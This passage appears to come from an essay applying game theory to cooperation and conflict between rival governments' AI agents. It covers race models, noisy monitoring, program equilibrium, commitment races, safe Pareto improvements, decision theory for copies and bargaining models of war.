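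An agent that considers only the current round can also miss the danger of cutting corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who both cut corners get 2 each per round, while two careful players get only 1 each, so there is no dilemma within a single round. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the accumulated risk of losing everything. Mutual caution is therefore the better outcome once p is above about 13 per cent.

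A shared danger can partly replace the threat of punishment as a reason to cooperate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Two firms that start level do better by keeping pace with safety research for ever than by racing for ever if the disaster risk from racing outweighs the extra profit growth. For example, if racing would raise profit growth by 4 percentage points a year, keeping pace is better when racing carries a constant disaster risk above about 4 per cent a year.

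What the firms do also depends on the level of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint between firms that are level is not, at least if each firm responds only to the current state of the race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk racing stops being one. Faster safety research favours pacing, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium even when it nearly matches the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, and a player that also cared about harm to the public would have more reason to hold back.

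### Accidents and noise

A's agent may see a network fail without knowing whether B caused it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study the same difficulty in a cartel. Each firm has agreed to produce less to keep the price high, but it can see only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

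In this equilibrium, every firm knows that nobody cheats, so each can work out that a low price must come from weak demand. They still start the price war, because if they ignored low prices, each would have reason to overproduce and the cartel would collapse. In one example from Green and Porter, firms that check prices weekly have a ten-week price war about once a year. These numbers are close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

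The same trade-off arises for A and B. Suppose a shared monitoring service counts an average of two unexplained network faults a month when both sides show restraint and six when one side presses. The agents treat five or more faults in a month as an alarm. If faults occur independently, the chance of an alarm in a given month is about 5 per cent when both sides show restraint and 71 per cent when one side presses.

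With a monthly δ of 0.9, one month of mutual pressing after each alarm is too short to deter a breach. Two months are just enough, and each government then averages about 2.8. If an alarm led to permanent punishment, the average would be only about 2.4, because a false alarm would end cooperation after about 19 months on average. Forgiveness therefore raises the average by about 0.4, but only if it follows a punishment long enough to deter a breach. Better sensors would also help. With these payoffs, responding to alarms with mutual pressing can work only if an alarm is more than twice as likely after a breach as without one, however patient the governments are.

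Mutual pressing is a wasteful punishment because it hurts the innocent side too. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) proves that sufficiently patient players can still achieve any payoffs in the folk theorem's range if the public evidence distinguishes one player's breach from another's. For A and B, this means evidence that shows which of them was responsible for an intrusion. If the evidence pointed to A, then A could restrain itself for a time while B pressed. Their combined payoff during the punishment would be 5 per period, instead of the 2 they would get if both pressed.

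In these models, everyone sees the same signal. Conflict can last longer when only one side sees it. Suppose each agent copies the other's last move, and A's agent mistakes an ordinary fault for an intrusion by B. A presses in the next period while B still holds back. In the following period, B copies A and presses, while A copies B and holds back. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, with an average payoff of about 2.5 each, until another mistake or a deliberate act of forgiveness breaks the pattern.

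### Why rationality does not choose between equilibria

According to the folk theorem, as Rasmusen (1992) summarizes it, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Cooperation can be one of them. Permanent rivalry is also one, at every discount factor, because mutual pressing is an equilibrium when the game is played once.

Some cooperative equilibria are also very unequal. Suppose A always restrains itself while B presses every second period, and any departure leads to permanent mutual pressing. With a δ of 0.9, A averages about 1.5 and B about 4. A accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. If A insists on mutual restraint while B insists on this unequal pattern, both can end up in permanent conflict, even though each one's strategy is part of some equilibrium. Commitments made in advance can lock them into this conflict.

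An agent that does not know its rival's strategy can at least weigh the risks. The table compares the trigger strategy with pressing in every period, using A's average payoffs at a δ of 0.9. The last two columns add a 30 per cent chance that a side which presses alone in the first period wins a lasting lead and leaves its rival with 0 from then on.

| A's strategy | No lasting lead: B uses the trigger | No lasting lead: B always presses | Lasting lead possible: B uses the trigger | Lasting lead possible: B always presses |
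|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.63 |
| **Always press** | 1.4 | 1 | 2.48 | 1 |

Both halves of the table are stag hunts. If there is no lasting lead to win, A should try the trigger strategy even if it thinks B is only 6 per cent likely to do the same, because A loses little from one period of exploitation compared with what it gains from a long run of mutual restraint. The chance of a lasting lead raises the required probability to about 42 per cent, although restraint is still an equilibrium because 0.3 is below 4/9.

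To sustain mutual restraint, rational agents need to be open to agreement before a breach and slow to forgive after one. Restraint is better for both than permanent rivalry, so they have reason to agree to it. But after a breach, both would also gain by returning to restraint at once. If they always agreed to skip the punishment, an agent would lose nothing by a breach, and neither would have reason to show restraint.

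Doubt about the rival's rationality does not narrow the range of possible outcomes much either. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the kind of irrational behaviour players fear can support every outcome in the folk theorem, even when the probability of that behaviour is tiny.

The two sides therefore need something outside the payoffs to align their expectations. The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised focal points, which are outcomes that both sides see as the obvious ones to settle on. "No intrusion into hospitals" is easier to settle on than "no more than ten intrusions a month", because a complete ban leaves no number to argue over. An equal division can also be a focal point, and Hammond and colleagues note that many theorists want the choice of equilibrium to respect symmetry between the players, though it is disputed whether a single right equilibrium can always be found. Symmetry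 also gives less guidance when governments are unequal, because equal payoffs, equal gains and equal numbers of intrusions would then require different agreements.

AI agents trained on similar material may find the same outcomes obvious, but different training can produce conflicting conventions. Hammond and colleagues tested this by training two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 on rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, one on the American convention of moving right and the other on the Indian convention of moving left. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. A's and B's agents could have a similar problem if one treats scanning a foreign network as routine and the other treats it as a breach.

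### Do faster agents help?

AI agents could make restraint easier to sustain by finding breaches sooner, but the benefit of speed depends on which step it shortens. Suppose B takes six months to discover hidden access and a week to decide how to respond. An agent that retaliates at once saves only a week, while one that finds the access in a month saves five months. But if A's agent also exploits the access faster, A may gain just as much before B notices, and w need not fall. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before rivals can see new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before the other responds.

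Acting and receiving information faster can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes players more patient; a shorter time for which players must keep to an action; and a shorter delay before they receive the accumulated information. If monitoring is perfect, all three are equivalent. If it is imperfect, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two always harm it when the interest rate is already low.

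The monitoring example illustrates why. An agent that judges each hour separately will rarely see more than one fault, and a single fault is only three times as likely when the rival is pressing, whereas five faults in a month are more than 13 times as likely. To deter a breach on the hourly evidence, each fault would have to trigger nearly 16 days of mutual pressing. Since chance produces a fault about every 15 days, the two sides would spend roughly half their time pressing each other, and their average payoff would be about 2, compared with 2.8 under the monthly rule.

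Even with a monthly rule, early reports can weaken the incentive to hold back. If the agents receive a report of five faults by the tenth day, punishment is already certain, and pressing for the rest of the month carries no further penalty. Reporting only at the end of the month avoids this.

Governments that are patient enough can often take time to check an alarm before they respond. In the calculation without noise or lasting leads, a monthly δ of 0.9 allowed a delay of six months. The case for automatic retaliation is strongest where the rival could secure a lasting lead while people check the evidence. But if retaliation is automatic in those cases, a false alarm could start a conflict before anyone notices the mistake.

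## Agents that can read or resemble each other

The threat of later punishment gives A and B no reason for restraint if their agents meet only once, and too little reason if a single breach is likely to win a lasting lead. Restraint may still be possible if each agent can read the other's program before acting, because it can then base its choice on what that program will do. It may also be possible if both agents run on the same model, because each can then treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Similar agents may decide alike even if neither can inspect the other's program.

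### Programs that read each other

A computer program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds a game on this dual role, which he credits to the mathematician John von Neumann. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and each then picks an action for its player. A and B could both submit this one:

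> If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, press.

If both governments submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits a different program, B's program presses and A gets at most 1. Neither government gains if it alone changes its program, so this is an equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The agents never need to meet again, because B's program responds to A's deviation within the same encounter.

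The method works beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria in a single encounter can produce nearly the same range of payoffs as very patient players can get in a repeated game under the folk theorem. The range excludes only payoffs that the players cannot reach by choosing independently.

The test for identity is brittle, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself because the copy has a trivial change, such as an added comment that doesn't affect what it does. Two governments that write their own software would almost never produce identical files. A government could give its program a list of acceptable rivals, but people would then have to judge every program in advance.

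### Proofs and simulations

A more flexible program bases its choice on what its rival will do, not on how the rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The outcome when two FairBots meet is not obvious, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

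The two programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove the statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". Löb's theorem says that whenever a suitable formal system can prove a statement of this form, it can also prove the conclusion without assuming the condition. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it.

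No rival can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. Its main weakness, according to Barasz and colleagues, is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain more by defecting. Before cooperating, their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. If B had appointed an agent that always cooperates, A would get 3 with FairBot and 5 with PrudentBot.

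A real program cannot search for proofs without limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Earlier work had shown that two copies of it still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Modern AI agents pose a harder problem because they are not short, readable programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

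Running the other program avoids the need for a proof, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that shows restraint with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. If that probability is 5 per cent and both governments use the program, the chain averages 19 simulations before a program shows restraint without running another. Every earlier program in the chain copies this result, so both agents show restraint. A program that always pressed would average 1.2 against this one, compared with 3 from mutual restraint.

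Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Programs that simulate their opponent can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so A and B would not need to choose the same method.

If there were a third government, each program would have to simulate two others, each of those would simulate two more, and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating.

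### Conditional commitment devices

A program is only one way to make a promise depend on the other side's promise. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) also counts contracts, newspaper advertisements and lawyers as commitment devices. In one of its examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The flexible lawyer works like the conditional agents that A and B could appoint.

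Promises that refer to each other can be contradictory. If two shops each advertise that they will charge 50 dollars less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other side's device rather than to the action it produces. Each shop's advertisement would then have to name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

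They prove that, with this rule, in any two-player game with a finite number of actions, some set of voluntary devices can support every payoff pair the players could reach together, provided each gets at least what it can secure alone. This includes payoffs that require a joint lottery. Suppose two players contest a prize worth 10. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. An even lottery to decide who gives way is worth 5 to each on average.

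The players can run such a lottery without a trusted third party. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. One player wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. Their devices then bind the loser to accept the result. Either player can guarantee even odds by choosing its number at random.

Like the folk theorem, this theorem covers very unequal outcomes as well as mutual restraint, and it does not predict which the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to agree on a contract if they can talk first.

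### Showing the program that really runs

All these results assume that the program A shows B is the one that determines what A does. As with a mandate, the program is difficult to inspect, and later changes to it are difficult to notice. It would also have to cover everything that could affect the action, including the model's parameters, its instructions, its software tools and any officials who can override it. A perfectly honest agent would give B little protection if a separate team in A's government could still plant the hidden access by hand.

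Giving a rival access to an agent can be risky. To simulate A's cyber agent, B needs a working copy, which it could also study to learn how A finds and repairs weak points. Clifton suggests a form of conditional disclosure in which copies of the agents could inspect each other and report back only what is necessary for an agreement.

But Clifton points out that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine each other's inner workings. Building a more transparent agent may also take time, and a government that feared falling behind might not want the delay.

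Partial access to a rival's program may still help agents cooperate. In the model that Duclaux and colleagues use, each program receives probabilities for what the other program might be. If these probabilities are the same whatever the rival submits, the game is the ordinary one, and certainty about the rival's program has the same effect as reading it in full. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain, as well as cooperation in simulated populations where more successful programs spread. The programs could not disguise themselves, but a rival government's agent might try to.

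### Incompatible demands

Commitments can lead to conflict even when each agent can read the other's perfectly. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that A and B both want a band of satellite frequencies worth 100, and their agents must agree how to divide it. If they fail, each side jams the other's signals and ends up with 20. Each agent can either stay flexible and accept as little as 40, or bind itself in advance to refuse anything below 60. Two flexible agents split the band equally.

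| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A commits to 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

If both agents commit to demanding 60 per cent of the prize, their demands total 120 per cent, and each gets 20 instead of the 50 from an equal split. Yet each commitment may have been rational when the agent made it. If A's agent thinks B's agent will stay flexible with probability q, committing has an expected utility of 20 + 40q, and staying flexible has 40 + 10q. Committing is better when q is above two thirds, so if each agent puts the probability at 70 per cent, both commit and each gets 20.

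Even agents that can read each other's commitments perfectly cannot escape incompatible commitments once they are bound by them, so reading helps only if an agent does it before committing. But an agent that waits lets its rival commit first, and once B has visibly committed to 60, the best A can do is accept 40. Each side therefore has reason to commit early, before it knows enough about the other to avoid a clash. This is the commitment race problem, which Clifton cites as one source of incompatible commitments. In the extreme case, an agent might refuse to read its rival's program at all, so that the rival's commitments could not influence it.

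The agents might not race to commit. In this example, an agent does better to stay flexible if it thinks its rival is likely to commit, so two agents that both foresee the race have a reason to hold back. Clifton also suggests building a fallback into the commitments, so that the agents bargain again if their commitments turn out to be incompatible. If they have also made incompatible commitments about the further round, the fallback only postpones the problem.

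The two sides can clash even if neither tries to exploit the other. A may sincerely believe that shares should reflect how much each country has invested in satellites, while B thinks they should reflect population, and each principle may give its supporter 60 per cent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why an agent might refuse an offer it considers unfair even when refusing leads to war. Committing to a standard of fairness protects an agent from the low offers it would get if it were known to accept anything better than war.

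Greater intelligence might not settle such a dispute, because any method of choosing between the standards also favours one side. The article argues that AI developers may be able to agree on compatible standards more easily than their systems could later, because the developers cannot yet tell which standard would benefit them. Similarly, A and B might agree more easily on a rule for dividing frequencies before they know which bands each will want.

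### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for safe Pareto improvements, which are Pareto improvements no matter how the players would otherwise have played the game. The players can agree to such a change without agreeing on who would have won.

Many attractive proposals do not meet this condition. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether two people would do better to play chicken or to receive $5 each. The answer depends on how they would play chicken. Similarly, an equal split of the frequencies is not a safe improvement, because a government whose agent would have won 60 loses by accepting 50.

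A safe improvement would make a clash less harmful without changing how the two sides bargain. Suppose both governments leave the band unused for a year, instead of jamming it, if their agents fail to agree. Each then gets 35 instead of 20. The governments also instruct their agents to bargain as if a failure to agree were still worth only 20. Agents that would have divided the band 60 to 40 or 50 to 50 still do, and if they would have clashed, each government gets 15 more.

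That instruction is essential. If the agents valued a clash at 35, committing would be worth 35 + 25q, which is more than 40 + 10q whenever q is above one third. With q at one half, two agents that would have stayed flexible and received 50 each would instead both commit and receive 35 each. Making a clash less damaging would therefore have left both governments worse off.

The argument also depends on the agents behaving in the new game as they would have in the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption: if two games have the same structure, and in neither is one action always worse than another, their outcomes correspond. This is plausible if only the label on the last option has changed from "jam" to "leave unused". Each government must also be able to check that its rival has made the same change, since otherwise it might leave the band unused while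 its rival jams it. Finally, both governments must refrain from giving their agents tougher mandates. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because the governments know that a clash would now do them less harm, even if their agents bargain as though it would do just as much.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another way for programs to make the improvement, called renegotiation. Each program first works out what the original strategies would produce, and if that result is inefficient, the programs replace it with one that is better for both sides. For A and B, the programs would find that the demands clash and switch to leaving the band unused before either side jammed anything. This requires each program to recognise that the other has a compatible procedure.

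Clifton describes a related proposal for dealing with threats. An AI system with a surrogate goal would respond to a threat of some harmless action just as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. If someone carried out that threat, the overseers would lose nothing they cared about.

### Two copies facing the same choice

Two agents may be copies of the same model even if neither can read the other's program. This could happen if rival governments both built their agents on a model that anyone can download. Even models from different companies can behave alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found similarities in the errors such models make and in how they approach strategic decisions.

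Suppose A's agent believes that B's agent will make the same choice as it does with probability r, whichever choice that is. If A's agent restrains itself, it can expect B's to do so with probability r, which gives an expected utility of 3r. If it presses, it can expect B's agent to press with probability r and to show restraint otherwise, which gives r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Restraint is better when

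3r > 5 − 4r, which means r > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

This is the advice of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. Causal decision theory instead judges an action by its effects. A's choice does not cause B's, so if A follows causal decision theory, it treats the probability that B will show restraint as fixed when comparing its options. Pressing then gains A 2 over restraint if B restrains itself and 1 if B presses, so A presses at every value of r, even 1.

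The evidential case is strongest for exact copies in exactly the same situation. Whatever reasoning leads one copy to press will lead the other to press too, so neither can press alone and get 5. Either both show restraint and each gets 3, or both press and each gets 1.

A defender of causal decision theory can reply that this comparison credits restraint with a benefit it does not cause. The two agents match because of their shared training, which is already over. Restraint by A's agent would be evidence that B's agent will also show restraint, but would not cause it to do so. Whatever B's agent is about to do, A gets more by pressing. Philosophers disagree in the same way over Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between boxes of money after a reliable predictor has filled them according to a forecast of that choice.

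In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport made an older argument for cooperation that does not mention copies or computers. He argued that two rational players should cooperate if each knows the other is rational. Barasz and colleagues recount that Howard later compared such players to two good students who are given the same sum and are bound to reach the same answer. If both players will make the same choice, each should choose the action that is better when both take it. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality and thought it was justified if a player knows that the other has similar mental abilities.

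That last step is the weakest. Two students get the same answer to a sum because it has only one correct answer, but the players disagree about whether cooperation is correct. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player has to consider opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. His objection is strong when the opponent is merely intelligent, but weak when it is an exact copy. Some philosophers go further than evidential decision theory and argue that the choices of exact copies are logically linked, because the same computation produces both.

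### What a mismatch would mean

The threshold of 5/7 depends on what the rival does when the choices do not match. Let x be the probability that B's agent restrains itself if A's does, and y the probability that it restrains itself if A's presses. For an evidential agent, restraint is better when

3x > 1 + 4y.

Setting x to r and y to 1 − r gives 5/7. But an agent might instead assume that a rival that does not copy its restraint will press, as standard game theory recommends, and that a rival will never show restraint if the agent presses. Then y is zero, and x only needs to be above 1/3.

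Kundu and colleagues use a related idea to define an equilibrium between similar agents. An agent considering a departure from a shared plan assumes that the other will depart in the same way with probability b and otherwise keep to the plan. If the plan is mutual restraint, switching to pressing has an expected utility of b + 5(1 − b), which is no better than the 3 from restraint when b is at least 1/2. If the plan is mutual pressing, switching to restraint has an expected utility of 3b, which is no better than the 1 from pressing when b is at most 1/3. A reported similarity of 60 per cent would therefore support restraint if it meant b, but would be too low if it meant the r in the first calculation.

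A high rate of agreement may also be no evidence that one agent will match the other's restraint. Suppose two unrelated agents each press 95 per cent of the time, for independent reasons. Their choices match in about 90 per cent of cases, well above 5/7. Yet if A's agent restrains itself, the probability that B's does the same is still only 5 per cent. Restraint then has an expected utility of 0.15, compared with 1.2 for pressing. The overall rate of agreement doesn't measure how much the choice of A's agent changes what it should expect of B's, which is what matters for the decision.

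### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Governments can use similarity without taking a side on decision theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies two principals who each choose a policy for their agent. Before acting, each agent sees a single number indicating how different the two policies are. A typical policy cooperates if this number is below some threshold and defects otherwise. If a principal makes its policy more aggressive, the reported difference rises, and the other agent becomes more likely to defect. The principal's choice therefore has an ordinary causal effect on its rival's agent.

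In one example, a principal's payoff is 3 if both agents cooperate, 4 if only its own agent defects, 0 if only the other agent defects and 1 if both defect. The reported difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds them, so both agents always cooperate. If one principal lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9, its own agent defects 20 per cent of the time and the other agent defects 10 per cent of the time. That principal's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so it has no reason to make the change.

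The same measure would not work for A and B. Pressing alone has a payoff of 5 for them, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 would raise A's average payoff from 3 to 3.08. To deter A when both agents are close to full restraint, B's probability of pressing would have to rise by at least two thirds as much as A's, but it rises by only half as much. The measure would have to be more sensitive to differences to deter A.

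Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how similar two programs are can, if the measure is suitable, support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other program. Similarity may also make it easier to choose between those outcomes. In symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, the best equilibrium pays both players equally, given some natural conditions on the measure. The payoff table is symmetric but does not quite meet the fixed-amount condition, because pressing gains a player 2 if the other shows restraint and only 1 if the other presses.

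To see whether agents could learn this kind of cooperation, the researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which each network receives −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both defect. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks thus needed this initial training to cooperate, and they became less cooperative as they continued to train against each other.

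### How alike would rival agents be?

Exact copies are rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents would need the same underlying model, numerical compression, surrounding software and instructions. A's and B's agents would differ at least in their instructions, since one works for A and the other for B. That difference might not matter if the instructions were identical except that A and B were swapped, and the two governments were in equivalent positions. But if A is ahead of B in cyber capabilities, the agents face different decisions, and the same reasoning can lead one to press and the other to hold back.

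Several small differences between two agents can together change what an evidential agent would do. Suppose the agents start as exact copies, but differences in their mandates, prompts and later training each have a 10 per cent chance of reversing one agent's choice relative to the other's. If these effects are independent, the choices match with a probability of about 76 per cent, which is still above the threshold of 5/7. If each chance is 15 per cent, the probability falls to about 67 per cent, and an evidential agent would press.

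Shared origins do not guarantee a shared idea of fairness either. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the same training procedure can produce incompatible rules for bargaining, because training starts from random values. In the dispute over frequencies, two copies that both thought shares should follow investment could agree on 60 for A and 40 for B, but if each copy favoured whatever principle helped its own government, each would demand 60 for its own side.

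Governments also have an incentive to secretly retrain their agents to weaken the correlation, just as they have an incentive to secretly change a mandate. The more likely B's agent thought such retraining was, the less it could infer about the choice of A's agent from its own. A similarity score could restore some of its confidence, but only if an inspector whom both governments trust computed it from the agents they actually use.

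## The argument that sharing information is efficient

Inspection can tell a government how its rival's agent will choose. Each side also holds other information that its rival could use, such as a warning about an incident or the true cost to it of a fight. There is a simple argument that rational agents should share such information:

1. Both sides can use the same information, and neither uses it up.
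2. A decision-maker that is free to ignore information cannot expect to lose by receiving it at no cost.
3. Conflict destroys value, so some settlement is better for both sides than fighting.
4. The sides miss that settlement because each is uncertain about the other's strength and resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than give way.

Sharing information should therefore raise the two sides' combined payoff. Each premise has exceptions, and even where the conclusion is true, the side that shares may gain nothing.

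### Using information without using it up

A can tell B how to remove the escaped program and still know how to remove it, whereas giving B half of its satellites would leave A with half as many. Copying information uses almost no resources, so information that is useful to both sides brings a larger total benefit when both have it.

A still has the information after sharing it, but may lose the advantage it gave. For example, hidden access to B's networks is valuable only until B learns of the weak point and repairs it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes the same point about troop numbers and advanced weapons. The premise is most likely to hold for information that keeps its value to A after B has it, such as how to remove the program.

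### Free information and a single decision-maker

Suppose A's agent must decide whether to take the country's hospitals offline for a day, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the escaped program is about to reach them. Going offline means a loss of 2, and an infection means a loss of 8. Without more information, the agent should keep the hospitals online, at an expected loss of 1.6. If B could tell it for certain whether the program was coming, it would take them offline only when necessary, and the expected loss would fall to 0.4. A detector that is right 80 per cent of the time would reduce the expected loss to 0.96.

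The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that if one source of information is equivalent to another with random errors added, no decision-maker, whatever its goals, can expect to do better with the noisier source. This is true only on average, because even a good detector sometimes gives a false alarm. The result also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker knows, but in a game the other player usually does.

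*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) builds on Blackwell's work to study how better information affects conflict. In its model, two sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes. The side that concedes gets 1, its rival gets 1 plus the benefit of prevailing, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Each side has only an estimate of its own benefit. If the sides start out alike and both estimates become more accurate, peace becomes more likely and both sides' expected payoffs rise.

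Suppose each side's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The paper's formula then gives a chance of about 80 per cent that someone concedes before a disaster if each side knows little more than the average benefit, and about 87 per cent if each knows its own benefit exactly. The chance rises because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes early, and this more than offsets the effect of a side holding out longer when it learns it has a lot to gain.

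This is evidence for the value of knowing one's own interests, not of disclosing them, because each side's estimate stays private. Sorokin and Winter find that even this kind of information can make peace less likely when the sides start out unequal and one side's information improves slightly.

### Why some settlement is better than fighting

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) provides a simple model for the premise about conflict. A's and B's dispute over satellite frequencies can serve as an example again, with new illustrative numbers. The whole band is worth 1, and the two sides can divide it or fight for all of it. A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and would lose 0.1 from the fighting whatever the outcome, so a fight is worth 0.5 to A. B would win with probability 0.4. A fight is worth 0.1 to B if its loss from the fighting is 0.3, and 0.35 if that loss is only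 0.05.

A prefers a settlement to fighting if it gets more than 0.5, and a high-cost B does if it gets more than 0.1. Both sides therefore gain if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.9. With a low-cost B, A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.65. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting, which is 0.4 if B's cost is high and 0.15 if it is low.

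The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides disagree about it. Neither side must prefer a gamble on the whole prize to a certain share of the same average value. And the sides must be able to divide the prize.

Fearon thinks all three are usually reasonable. Rivals can make an indivisible prize divisible with payments, links to other issues or a lottery. Some Mafia bosses reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But domestic politics can rule out these solutions. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone proposed letting the two candidates take turns on it.

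### What uncertainty costs, and who gains when it ends

Suppose A does not know whether fighting would cost B 0.3 or 0.05. It puts the probability of the higher cost at q and makes one final demand, which B must either accept or fight. A has two sensible choices. It can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which only a high-cost B will accept. The larger demand has an expected payoff of

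0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q,

which is more than 0.65 when q is above 0.375. The next table compares what happens when A is uncertain with what happens when it learns B's true cost before making its demand.

| | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Total | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 0.5, A is uncertain** | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.925 | 50% |
| **q = 0.5, A knows B's cost** | 0.775 | 0.225 | 1 | 0% |
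| **q = 0.3, A is uncertain** | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 | 0% |
| **q = 0.3, A knows B's cost** | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1 | 0% |

When q is 0.5, A demands 0.9 and a low-cost B fights. Each fight destroys 0.15, so disclosure, which prevents these fights, saves 0.075 on average. A gets all of the saving, because after disclosure it demands as much as B will accept. A low-cost B gets 0.35 whether it fights or settles, and a high-cost B gets 0.1 with or without disclosure.

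When q is 0.3, A makes the safe demand of 0.65, so there is no conflict to prevent. Disclosure only lets A demand more from a high-cost B, which moves 0.075 from B to A on average. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. In this case, for example, A is uncertain about B's resolve and B has reason to hide it, yet they do not fight.

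Sharing can therefore be efficient even when the side that shares doesn't gain from it. At q = 0.5, B has no reason to disclose its costs, and at q = 0.3 it has a reason not to. This depends on A making the last offer. If B made it, B would offer A 0.5 and keep the rest whatever its own costs were, so A's ignorance of those costs would make neither side worse off.

At q = 0.5, A could use part of the saving to reward disclosure by promising to demand only 0.6 from a B that proves its costs are low. A's average payoff would then be 0.75 instead of 0.7, and a low-cost B would get 0.4 instead of 0.35. But A must be able to bind itself to this promise, because once it has seen the proof, it would do better to demand 0.65. At q = 0.3 there is no saving to divide, so no reward can leave both governments better off on average.

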